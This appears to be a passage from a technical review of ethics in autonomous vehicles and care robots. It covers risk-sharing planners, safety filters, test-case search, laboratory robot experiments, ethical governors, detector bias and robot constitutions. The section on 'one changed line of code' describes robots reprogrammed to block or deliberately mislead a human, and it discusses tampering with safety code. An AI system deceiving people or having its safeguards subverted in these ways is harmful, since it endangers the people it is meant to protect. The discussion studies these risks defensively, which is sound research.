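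| Equality (J_E) | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Even shares |
| Maximin (J_M) | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 | Whoever could fare worst |
| Responsibility (J_R) | Each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for the danger | People who did not create the danger |

The planner combines them as

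J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight. The minus sign means that the planner gives less consideration to people who are responsible for a danger. A road user acquires responsibility by breaking traffic rules or by having had the means to avoid the collision, as a driver who runs into the car in front usually did. Motor vehicles always carry a little, in proportion to the risk that their mass brings to the road.

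Geisslinger and colleagues' printed formulas do not prevent the planner from trying to endanger a responsible person for no benefit, although the researchers say that giving J_R the same weight as J_B does. J_B divides the summed risks by the number of road users, but J_R does not. With five road users, one of whom has r = 0.5, each unit of that person's risk adds 0.2 to the cost through J_B and subtracts 0.5 through J_R, so these two terms together reward the car for endangering that person. Dividing both sums by the same number would fix this, and the error may be only in the paper. The simulations could not have exposed the problem because the researchers left out the responsibility term.

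### An illustration with two paths

In this invented example, a car can pass close to a pedestrian on path A or take path B, which is nearer to a parked lorry.

| Path | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Largest individual risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.011 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks path A, while one that minimises the largest individual risk picks path B. Path B cuts the pedestrian's risk by three quarters and raises total risk by 0.002.

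Which path the Munich planner chooses depends on its weights. With only the Bayes and equality terms, equally weighted, the total is 0.0085 + 0.015 = 0.0235 for path A and 0.0095 + 0.011 = 0.0205 for path B, so the planner takes path B, which has the lower total. It would choose path A only if the Bayes term had more than four times the weight of the equality term. The maximin term depends on harm alone, so it can't be calculated from risk figures like these.

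Small errors in the risk estimates can also change which path is favoured. If the pedestrian's true risk on path A were 0.014, minimising the largest risk would favour path A as well. None of these calculations accounts for the fact that the passenger chose the trip and benefits from it, while the pedestrian gets only the risk.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing motion planners. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner, which weighted its principles equally, with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that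 ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero whichever planner was used, so the comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Other road users faced much less risk with the ethical planner, especially pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the others because a collision does them more harm.

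The simulated crashes support the ethical planner less clearly. Harm to other road users as a group was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of crashes and to unavoidable inaccuracies in the risk model. The ethical planner clearly redistributed the risk it calculated, but the evidence that it would reduce injuries is weak. The selfish planner is also a weak baseline because it ignores the risk to everyone outside the car.

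The equal weights were only an example. Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend any weights or a maximum acceptable risk, and they say that society should decide both. Engineers can build a planner that follows a chosen distribution of risk, and the code for this one is public, but it does not include a distribution that people have agreed on.

### Risk from the other driver's seat

A car may calculate that it can safely cut in front of a slower vehicle even though the other driver has not seen it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a planner should also estimate the risk from that driver's point of view. They criticise the Munich planner for calculating every risk from the car's perspective, and say that it ignores differences in what road users know about one another and in how badly a collision would hurt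 them. The criticism about knowledge is fair, but the one about harm seems mistaken, because the Munich formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different changes in speed in the same collision.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner with three settings. The egoistic setting minimises risk estimated from the car's perspective, the altruistic setting minimises risk estimated from the other road users' perspective, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two. To estimate risk from the other road users' perspective, the planner assumes that they expect the car to follow its planned path, but with some uncertainty. Good models of that uncertainty do not exist yet, so the researchers set it by hand to low, moderate or high.

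The simulations covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were set at T-junctions and the rest at merging points and on a highway. Each scenario ran seven times: once in the egoistic setting, and once at each level of uncertainty in the collective and altruistic settings. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The average distance the car travelled in these two settings differed by no more than 2% in any type of scenario. The altruistic setting had the highest overall risk. It put the car in considerable danger without making other people consistently much safer than the collective setting did.

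In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let the vehicle pass first. In a merging scenario, the collective car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

The planner was built to minimise the quantities these percentages compare, so a reduction was to be expected. The useful finding is how little the car gave up for it. The percentages also measure risk as other drivers would estimate it. The simulated vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the simulations left out the main way that surprising a driver leads to a crash, which is that the driver brakes too hard or swerves.

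### Duties as constraints, other aims as costs

At Stanford University, Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed how ethics could enter a car's control layer. Many controllers repeatedly choose the commands with the lowest total cost. For a car that should stay near a desired path and steer smoothly, the cost might be

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

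where e is the distance from the path at each moment, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. Gerdes and Thornton compare such a cost to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. They compare a constraint to deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties.

They make avoiding collisions a constraint. The alternative, as in planning, is to penalize collisions, but penalizing a collision with a pedestrian a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic.

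Constraints can conflict, and then no command satisfies them all. Gerdes and Thornton use soft constraints, which the car satisfies whenever possible and which impose very large penalties when they cannot all be met. The relative sizes of the penalties determine which constraints the car violates first. It should avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists above all, then other vehicles, then other objects.

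This ranking takes no account of how much harm each collision would do. Gerdes and Thornton chose it because a car's sensors supply too little information to predict injuries in detail, and they accept that it will sometimes give a worse result, such as causing serious property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. The Munich planner estimates harm from mass, speed and angle, which makes it better at comparing collisions but more exposed to errors in the estimates. Choosing between a path that passes a cyclist with 30 cm to spare and one that leaves 2 metres requires a cost function, because a ban on collisions permits both.

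Traffic laws look like natural constraints, but Gerdes and Thornton argue for treating them as costs because human drivers do. People cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van. In their simulations, a car meets an obstacle that blocks its lane:

| How the controller treats the edges of the lane | What the car does |
|---|---|
| As hard constraints, or with a very high cost for crossing | It stops behind the obstacle and stays there |
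| With a low cost for crossing the centre line, in a passing zone | It passes on the left if there is no oncoming traffic |
| With a high cost for the centre line and a lower one for the shoulder | It passes on the shoulder if that is safe |

The car that strictly obeys the law blocks the traffic behind it. Like the medicine robot that waits after a refusal, it avoids one wrong by not doing its job.

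Ethical motion planning has been tested on vehicles as well as in simulation. Thornton's *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018) reports experiments in which an autonomous vehicle steered along an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, under controllers with different design choices. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues modelled a crosswalk partly hidden from the car as a partially observable Markov decision process, so that the car accelerated or braked according to the estimated probability that someone was crossing. They ran the controller in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

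A track test of this kind shows that the software runs fast enough on a real car and that its priorities still hold with real steering and brakes. It cannot show how many injuries the software would prevent. But these experiments took place at least three years before the 2021 claim, which makes it harder to defend where control is concerned. Engineers could already build explicit ethical priorities into a working vehicle, at least for a few well-defined situations.

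### Filters that correct a command at the last moment

Engineers can also leave the original controller alone and add a filter between it and the motors. Control barrier functions are a common way to do this. The engineer writes a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

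where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command and α is a positive constant. If the proposed command fails this test, the filter substitutes the nearest one that passes. The inequality lets h shrink only in proportion to what remains of it, so a robot that starts on the safe side never crosses the limit.

Suppose a care robot must stay at least half a metre from a patient, h is its distance from her in metres minus 0.5, and α is 1 per second. At 2.5 metres, h is 2 and the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre it may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre it has to stop. If she walks towards it at 0.3 metres per second when h is 0.2, the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or more, because the gap may close at no more than 0.2.

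Like the proofs about planners, this guarantee depends on accurate perception. It also assumes that the robot can carry out the command, which is not the case when, for example, a robot must retreat but is backed against a wall.

Some dangers depend on more than distance. A robot arm can safely carry an empty cup over a laptop, but not a full cup. Some recent filters therefore add limits that depend on what objects are. A language model can supply the rule that a full cup should not pass over a laptop, and software can then turn the space above the laptop into a region that the barrier function keeps the cup out of. The mathematics guarantees that the cup stays out of that region, but the language model may miss other rules, and the robot may be unable to tell whether the cup is full.

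### Searching for revealing test cases

A robot can pass thousands of simulated scenarios if none of them contains the situation it handles badly. Simulations also take time, and people can judge only a limited number of results. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the scenarios most worth running.

The method builds two statistical models as it runs. One predicts measurable results from the details of a scenario, such as how much damage a fire would do. The other predicts how a stakeholder would rate those results, based on the stakeholder's choices between pairs of outcomes. Both are Gaussian processes, which give a measure of uncertainty with every prediction. To choose the next pair of scenarios, the method adds up how much each model would learn from them and how highly the stakeholder would be expected to rate them. The expected rating directs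 the search towards the cases the stakeholder asked for, and the other two terms keep it from settling on familiar ones.

In one test, a simulated drone looks for fire in a neighbourhood and decides whether to spray retardant. Thirty numbers describe each scenario, but only nine matter. These set the positions of a museum, a gas station, a food court and housing, and the density of the trees. The testing method searched for layouts in which spraying would cause heavy chemical damage and fire could spread easily. It found higher-scoring cases than random sampling and three other methods did, and covered more of the possible scenarios. Removing either the learning terms or the preference term made the results worse.

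Two other tests used simulated power grids, where the method chose where to install small energy sources and how much reactive power each could supply. On the larger grid, which had 40 numbers to set, the two-stage method succeeded, but a single model linking scenarios directly to preferences failed. A further study dealt with routes through city traffic. Parashar and colleagues claim that their method produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as rival methods and improved coverage 1.25-fold.

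The power-grid search was closer to design than to testing. It looked for the layouts its stakeholder would like best, those that served neglected areas at low cost, whereas the drone search looked for problems. GPT-4o, a language model, stood in for the stakeholders in these tests, following written instructions about what to prefer. The researchers then scored the results with formulas they had written to match the instructions. So the tests show that the method efficiently finds what someone has asked for, but not whether residents or firefighters would ask for the same things. The method also needs a complete list of the relevant measurements before it starts, so it has no basis for finding a problem that nobody listed, such as smoke drifting into a hospital.

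### What simulation leaves out

The road users in both sets of CommonRoad simulations did not react to the car. If real pedestrians learn that autonomous cars always stop for them, some will step out without looking, which is partly why Geisslinger and colleagues wanted a responsibility term. Testing that term would require simulated people who respond to the car and change their habits over time.

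Perception was also much better than it would be on a road. The Munich simulations included uncertainty about where other road users would go next, but not about whether the car had detected them. If the perception software misses a cyclist, the planner leaves that cyclist out of its risk calculation entirely, including the total and the equality term. If the software detects some groups of people less reliably than others, a planner designed to share risk fairly will share it unfairly, and the unfairness won't appear in its own risk figures. Track tests use real sensors, but on a closed course the testers decide who appears and where.

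The harm figures also have limits. The researchers trained the Munich model on American crash data but applied it to scenarios in Europe and China, where the mix of vehicles differs. Crash records from public roads are the only direct check on whether a planner's estimates match the injuries people suffer.

All of these planners and controllers also treat ethics almost entirely as a matter of physical risk and traffic law. That covers a good deal of the ethics of driving, but much less of the ethics of elder care. A robot could always keep far enough from a patient to have no risk of collision, and still follow her to the bathroom or block the door while it repeats its question about the tablet.

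## Laboratory experiments with robots that predict harm

A care robot that always keeps a safe distance from a patient will also keep that distance while she walks towards a wet floor. To help her, it would have to predict that she is about to slip, find a movement that would prevent the fall, and accept some risk of bumping into her. Roboticists have given small laboratory robots a simple version of this ability and tested it with other robots standing in for people.

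### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, equipped a robot with a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats five steps:

1. A tracking system gives the simulation the current position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next, together with what the other person would do in the meantime.
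3. An evaluator scores the danger of each outcome, for the robot and for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. A rule compares the scores. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the rule favours the actions that are safest for the robot. Otherwise it favours those that leave the person least unsafe.
5. The engine passes the weighted actions to the controller, which selects one.

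Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a person who are both close to a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

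A robot that looked after only itself would turn left or stand still. Under the rule, the robot turns right and causes a minor collision to prevent a fatal fall. The rule gives the person absolute priority, so the robot would also destroy itself to reduce her danger from 2 to 1. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but less so for one that other patients depend on.

### Rescues from a virtual hole

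The trials used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, the stand-in for a human, could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual 60 cm square. A's engine ran on a laptop and, every half second, simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. The researchers replaced the hand-assigned danger scores with a formula that drew A towards its goal and, more strongly, towards any robot in danger.

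On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path, and H's obstacle avoidance turned H away. A then continued to its goal. This worked in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs.

In the last set of trials, two stand-ins approached the hole simultaneously from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A rescued both in 3, one in 16, and neither in 14, so it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs. It failed because the engine made a new choice every half second with no memory of the last one. When both robots were in equal danger, A kept switching between them until it was too late. It succeeded when small differences in starting position or timing made one robot appear to be in danger first.

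Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule, but they left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This was scrupulous but seems too cautious. A coin toss would have given both robots an equal chance of rescue, and few ethical theories prefer two deaths to one.

In the blog post *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not expect an ethicist to accept it as ethical in any formal sense. An ethicist quoted on Robohub thought the robot could be said to attend to one kind of moral consideration, but not to choose the right action all things considered.

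The engine's predictions also depend on the other party behaving simply. It assumed that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed, which was nearly true of H, but a patient who sees a robot coming will react to it. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes two robots, each with a consequence engine, that had to pass each other. Usually one turned aside first and they passed easily, but sometimes both turned at once and blocked each other again, like two people in a corridor.

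### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the idea to two physical Nao humanoid robots. They used Asimov's three laws as the ethical code for the test. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

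The blue robot had an "ethical layer" that simulated its options about once a second. The red robot played the human and could give spoken orders. Two small tables marked possible destinations, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The layer calculated the safety of each robot from its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

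The safety score is 0.08 at the table and 0.92 half a metre away. The layer treated the human as safe above 0.75, or about 36 cm from the table. If an action would leave the human safe, the layer rated it by the blue robot's safety and by whether the action followed orders. Otherwise, the rating depended only on the human's safety.

| Situation | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal is dangerous, and the human stands still and gives no order | It went to the safe table instead |
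| The human orders it to the dangerous table | It obeyed |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table | It stopped the human by going closer to the danger itself |
| The human does the same after ordering the blue robot to the other table | It stopped the human first and then carried out the order |

The behaviour followed the order of the laws in all four experiments. Vanderelst and Winfield ran five trials of at least the first three, which is too few to establish reliability. A robot that succeeded 55% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about one time in twenty. They also slowed the human to about 3 cm per second to give the blue robot more room to intercept, but the blue robot itself moved at about 8 cm per second, slower than almost anyone who can walk.

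The blue robot used the direction of the human's head to work out where it was going, because both robots turned to face their goals. Vanderelst and Winfield thought modelling the human could be the hardest part of an ethical layer, though they expected it to be feasible for robots with narrow jobs. They cite RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the body to estimate how comfortable a person is as it lifts them out of bed.

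The laws would work badly in a care robot because they put a person's safety above her instructions. A medicine robot that followed them would override a patient's refusal whenever it carried a risk of harm. The Andersons' robot instead weighs the patient's autonomy against the harm.

### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, then showed how easily someone could turn the mechanism against the people it was meant to protect. The two Naos played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball, with two marked positions on the floor instead of cups. Only the blue robot knew which position was correct. It could do nothing, go to either position, or point to either one, and it assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed.

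For each option, the software calculated how desirable the predicted outcome was for the human (q_h) and for the robot itself (q_e). A single line of code combined the two values into the score that the robot maximised.

| Version | Score | Human heads for the correct position | Human heads for the wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | The robot does nothing | It points to the correct one, and the human switches |
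| Competitive | q_e | It goes there itself and blocks the human | It goes to the correct one and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | −q_h | It points to the wrong one, and the human switches | It does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield show three repetitions of each situation. The small number matters less here than in the rescue trials, because a single run is enough to prove that changing a line of code can produce this behaviour.

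In the earlier version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield advocated ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse. When the paper appeared at a conference two years later, they drew a much harsher conclusion from the same experiments, expressing serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars at all (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018). Winfield's opinion had changed in the same way. In a blog post, he thought the benefits far outweighed the risks (Winfield, 2016), but in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, on Robohub, he was no longer sure.

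Vanderelst and Winfield worried most about tampering. A manufacturer could hide behaviours that exploit vulnerable users, an owner or technician could choose bad settings, or a hacker could change the ethics of a whole fleet of cars. To prevent bad settings, they recommended hard-coding the ethics so that users and engineers cannot adjust them. That would also stop staff from replacing SLEEC rules while a robot is working. Encryption would help against hackers, but they doubted that it would stop the most determined.

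The experiment shows that, in this design, helpful and harmful behaviour depend on the same predictions and differ only in how the software scores them. Vanderelst and Winfield call this "hardly surprising". Any planner that maximises a quantity will minimise it if someone reverses its sign.

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot with explicit ethics is more dangerous than one without, because its behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can change, whereas turning an ordinary robot into a weapon is far more difficult. The experiment does not prove this, because they did not attack both kinds of robot. Simple safety software can have the same weakness. The control barrier function that kept a care robot half a metre from a patient contains no ethical reasoning, but if someone reversed the sign of h, it would force a robot 2.5 metres away to approach her at 2 metres per second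 or more.

Their argument is stronger when applied to deception. The aggressive robot could mislead the human only because it had a model of how the human would respond to pointing. A robot with a better model of what people want and whom they trust could help them more, but it could also do subtler harm if someone corrupted it. That is a good reason to protect the scoring code and test for tampering, but a weaker reason to leave ethics out, since the robot may need much of the same knowledge about people to do its job.

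### A governor for patients and their carers

Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face until it no longer shows what she feels. Carers may then misread her, and the relationship suffers. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed a robot that sits in on therapy sessions and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk. They adapted it from Arkin's ethical governor for military robots, which could only permit or withhold fire. The new version has to choose among several interventions, so it uses if-then rules drawn from clinical literature.

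| Rule | What triggers an intervention |
|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above her average volume for too long |
| No foul language | She uses more than a set number of offensive words |
| No interrupting | She talks over the carer, apart from murmurs such as "uh-huh" |
| No withdrawal | She stays too quiet for too long |
| Stay until the end | The sensor in her seat detects nobody for too long |
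| Safety first | The situation matches a listed risk to the patient or the carer |

Five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behavior. The project began out of concern about carers who misunderstand patients, yet no rule detects a carer who talks over a patient or ignores her. The fifth rule also treats leaving the room as a violation, although an adult may have good reasons to end a session. Shim and Arkin chose these rules partly because a robot can detect the triggers reliably. They left out subtler signals, such as a slight change in the nuance of a sentence, so the ethical considerations the robot responds to depend partly on what its sensors can detect.

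The team later put the governor on a physical humanoid. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* reports that they staged and recorded several interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or over, and asked them in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately. The researchers then planned less accusatory wording and physiological sensors to detect emotions better, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers*. Interviews of this kind can identify tactless wording, but not whether carers treat patients better with the robot in the room.

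A follow-up model by Pettinati and Arkin (2018) addresses the original problem more closely. It checks for problems in the relationship between patient and carer, including those that arise when carers stigmatise patients for their blank expressions, and selects an intervention for the most urgent one.

### A robot arm that reads about its task

Two systems from 2026 use newer techniques, but their tests involved no physical robot. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* describes software that reads a written description of a robot arm's next task and either allows the task or moves the arm to a safe position. A small language model, trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, estimates the probability p that the task is unacceptable. The governor then calculates a risk score:

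R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U measures the model's uncertainty, and V is the variance of the probabilities it assigns to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". If R reaches a set threshold, the governor stops the task. Adding U makes sense for a cautious system, but V is greatest when the model is most certain, so the two terms partly cancel out.

In the classification test, the model correctly labelled 1,173 acceptable cases and 866 sensitive ones, but wrongly flagged 324 acceptable cases and missed 419 sensitive ones. Its accuracy was about 73%. It missed about a third of the sensitive cases and flagged just over a fifth of the acceptable ones. The paper calls the governor a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter should make more false alarms and fewer misses. The model's error on its training data fell almost to zero, while its validation loss (a measure of error on data held back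 from training) rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. The paper says this suggests overfitting, meaning that the model had largely memorised its training examples.

Even a perfect classifier would evaluate only the description. "Move the cup to the table" sounds harmless, and the governor would not detect a patient's hand in the way. The design leaves such hazards to other safety systems.

### A service robot that negotiates with itself

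A service robot may be guiding one person when another asks for help. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that settles this conflict by bargaining internally on behalf of both people. Each user gives the robot a profile that ranks, from 1 to 5, how much priority various groups should get.

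In the researchers' example, the robot is taking Alice to a bathroom when Bob asks it the way to a pharmacy. Alice has a small child and is in a hurry, and Bob is elderly. Alice ranks having a small child at 4, urgency at 3 and old age at 2. Bob ranks them at 5, 3 and 4. The robot begins with Bob's case. By Alice's ranks, his age counts for 2 and her conditions count for 7, so the robot rejects his request on her behalf. It then presents one of her conditions, for instance the child. By Bob's ranks, the child counts for 5 and his age for 4, so the robot accepts on his behalf and continues to the bathroom. Neither person learns anything about the other. If the bargaining fails, a default such as first come, first served applies, and certain emergencies override the process.

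Reichert and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled service robot with an arm. They invented ten users and tested every pair twice, with each member interrupting once, which made 90 cases. All 90 outcomes matched those the researchers had worked out by hand from the same profiles. Each decision took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including roughly 1 second of start-up time. These results show that the program computes what its designers intended, at a speed that would be tolerable in a shopping centre.

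Even when the method works as intended, the result may be unfair. Because it adds up ranks, three conditions ranked 2 outweigh one ranked 5. Users can also benefit from ranking selfishly. A user who gives 5 to her own conditions and 1 to everything else will reject nearly every interruption, and if the other user does the same, the first-come rule lets her keep the robot. Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate and leave strategic behaviour to future work. In practice, users might also disagree with the outcome of their own rankings once they had to wait.

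### Small trials and staged hazards

The physical experiments exposed the engine to real-world errors that proofs and simulations lack. Winfield and colleagues' robots drifted off course and started at slightly different times, but the engine still worked with one robot in danger because it corrected its predictions every half second. These trials took place before the 2021 claim, so they are weak evidence against it.

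These experiments are only limited evidence of how such robots would perform in real settings, because the researchers made everything except the choice of action easy. No person was in danger in any of the rescue trials. The hazard was a region already specified in the software, and an external camera system located the robots by their reflective markers. In the 2014 trials, the engine's model of the world was fixed in advance, so robot A could not have responded if the hole had moved. A care robot would have to detect a wet floor by itself and distinguish an unsteady person approaching it from a cleaner with a mop.

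The number of trials is also small. In 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two earlier projects that had put ethical principles on physical robots, one by the Andersons and one by their own group. Nallur points out that testing a robot's ethical behaviour requires careful, expensive experiments, which may explain why researchers stop after a handful of runs. So few runs would probably miss a failure that happens once in a hundred rescues, and a robot on a busy ward might attempt that many in a few months.

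Most of these researchers also designed the robot, chose the hazard and decided what counted as success. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) partly avoided this in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. In their simulation, a patient acknowledges a robot's reminder to take her medicine but does not take it. The robot can tell a care worker, record the missed dose or remind her again. Its adjustable "character" sets how much weight it gives her autonomy, her wellbeing and risk, and it may break a fixed rule only if both its character and stored expert opinion support doing so. A care practitioner with more than ten years' experience supplied the opinions, and ethicists assessed the robot's behaviour. However, the patient was a software agent, and the simulation assumed that the robot could detect with good accuracy whether she had swallowed the tablet.

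## Dataset tests of perception and of the AI models that run robots

Outside a simulation, a robot has to tell from its camera whether a patient has swallowed her tablet. Researchers can test this sort of ability without a robot. They collect pictures, videos or written scenes, ask people to label each with the right answer, and count how often the software's answers match. A dataset can cover thousands of cases, far more than the laboratory rescue trials did. Researchers have built several since the organisers of the 2021 workshop asked for them.

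### Pedestrians that detectors miss

A pedestrian detector is software that draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image. Its miss rate is the share of people it fails to find. If it misses one group more often than others, that group is in more danger, even if the car's planner distributes risk fairly.

The evidence is strongest for age. Martim Brandão, in *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms* (2019), labelled the people in a public set of photographs as children or adults, then compared the 24 best-performing detectors from a standard benchmark. All 24 missed children more often. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors and found that the share of children they missed was about 20% higher than the share of adults. Size probably explains some of this, because a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.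 Knowing this might help engineers close the gap.

The evidence on skin tone is more disputed. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that detectors performed worse on pedestrians with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the difference. Li and colleagues also reported lower accuracy for darker skin in an early version of their study and put that finding in its title, but the later version has a new title and makes age the main result. Skin tone is also harder to label than age, because a distant pedestrian may show only a few pixels of skin. Li and colleagues had about 20,000 labels for age but only about 3,500 for skin tone.

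All three studies tested published detectors on camera images. Carmakers rarely let outsiders test their software. Many automated cars also carry radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and both depend much less on skin colour. The studies are a good reason to test commercial cars for these gaps, but they do not show that any particular car has them.

There is less evidence about people who use wheelchairs, walking frames or crutches. In 2017, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues published more than 17,000 labelled images of people with and without mobility aids, and used them to train a detector for a hospital robot. Researchers could therefore already train a robot to detect mobility aids four years before the 2021 claim. Unusual behaviour is harder to cover in a dataset. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, has described testing driving models on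 a simulated version of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models drove into the simulated friend, and after more training on pictures of wheelchair users, they did so with greater confidence. This is only an anecdote, but it is plausible that pictures of ordinary wheelchair use would make a model surer that the chair was about to roll forwards.

### Rare facts and false alarms

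Pedestrians are common, so a detector gets plenty of practice. Many ethical considerations are rare, and that creates a problem even for very good software. Suppose a care robot checks whether a patient is frightened of the visitor in her room, and that this is true of one visit in 1,000. The software has 95% sensitivity, meaning it raises an alarm in 95% of the real cases, and 95% specificity, meaning it stays silent in 95% of the others. Over 100,000 visits, it would produce these results:

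| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is frightened | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Patient is not frightened | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. Nurses would answer about 54 alarms to find each frightened patient, and would probably stop answering long before that. The overall accuracy of 95% is misleading, because software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

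For half the alarms to be real, specificity would have to reach about 99.9%. If two checks made independent mistakes and both had to raise the alarm, the share of real alarms would rise to about 27%, but sensitivity would fall to 90%. Two programs that use the same camera, however, will often make the same mistake. The governor that reads a robot arm's task description is less accurate, and with its error rates only about one alarm in 320 would be real.

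The calculation also suggests checking only when the result is likely to matter. If one patient in ten who refuses a tablet is confused, about two-thirds of the same 95% software's alarms would be correct. A medicine robot that looks for confusion after a refusal therefore has an easier task than one that watches everybody all day. Some rare situations can't be narrowed down this way, and a machine may have only one chance to detect that a soldier is trying to surrender.

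### Models that reason and models that move

In many newer robots, a vision-language-action model turns images and instructions directly into movements. Developers increasingly put a second model above it to do the reasoning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind divides the work. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), observes the room, talks to people and works out the steps of a task. It hands each step to the action model, Gemini Robotics 2, which moves the robot's body. The reasoning model then tracks progress until the task is finished.

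If such a robot were asked to take a patient her tablet, the reasoning model would have to detect that she was asleep, and the action model would have to put the glass down without spilling it. This arrangement restores some of the transparency that end-to-end systems lose, because the reasoning model's instructions to the action model are text that an engineer can read. The engineer still cannot tell why the action model moved the arm as it did.

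### Robot constitutions

Developers can give such a model ethical rules by including them in its instructions. Roboticists call the list of rules a robot constitution. The idea comes from constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. An early robot constitution was written by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) argue in *SciFi-Benchmark* that this limits how well it can deal with the many unusual situations a robot might meet.

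*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark and tested whether software could write better constitutions, or sets of rules, for robots. The benchmark was built from real images and hospital injury reports, and it holds about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. "Semantic safety" means safety that depends on understanding what things are, such as knowing that a bottle of bleach should not go next to the lemonade. The researchers generated rules from the data, then used an automatic process to add nuance. A rule against touching people, for example, needs an exception for someone who is falling. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements about which behaviour was desirable matched people's 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions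 or with none.

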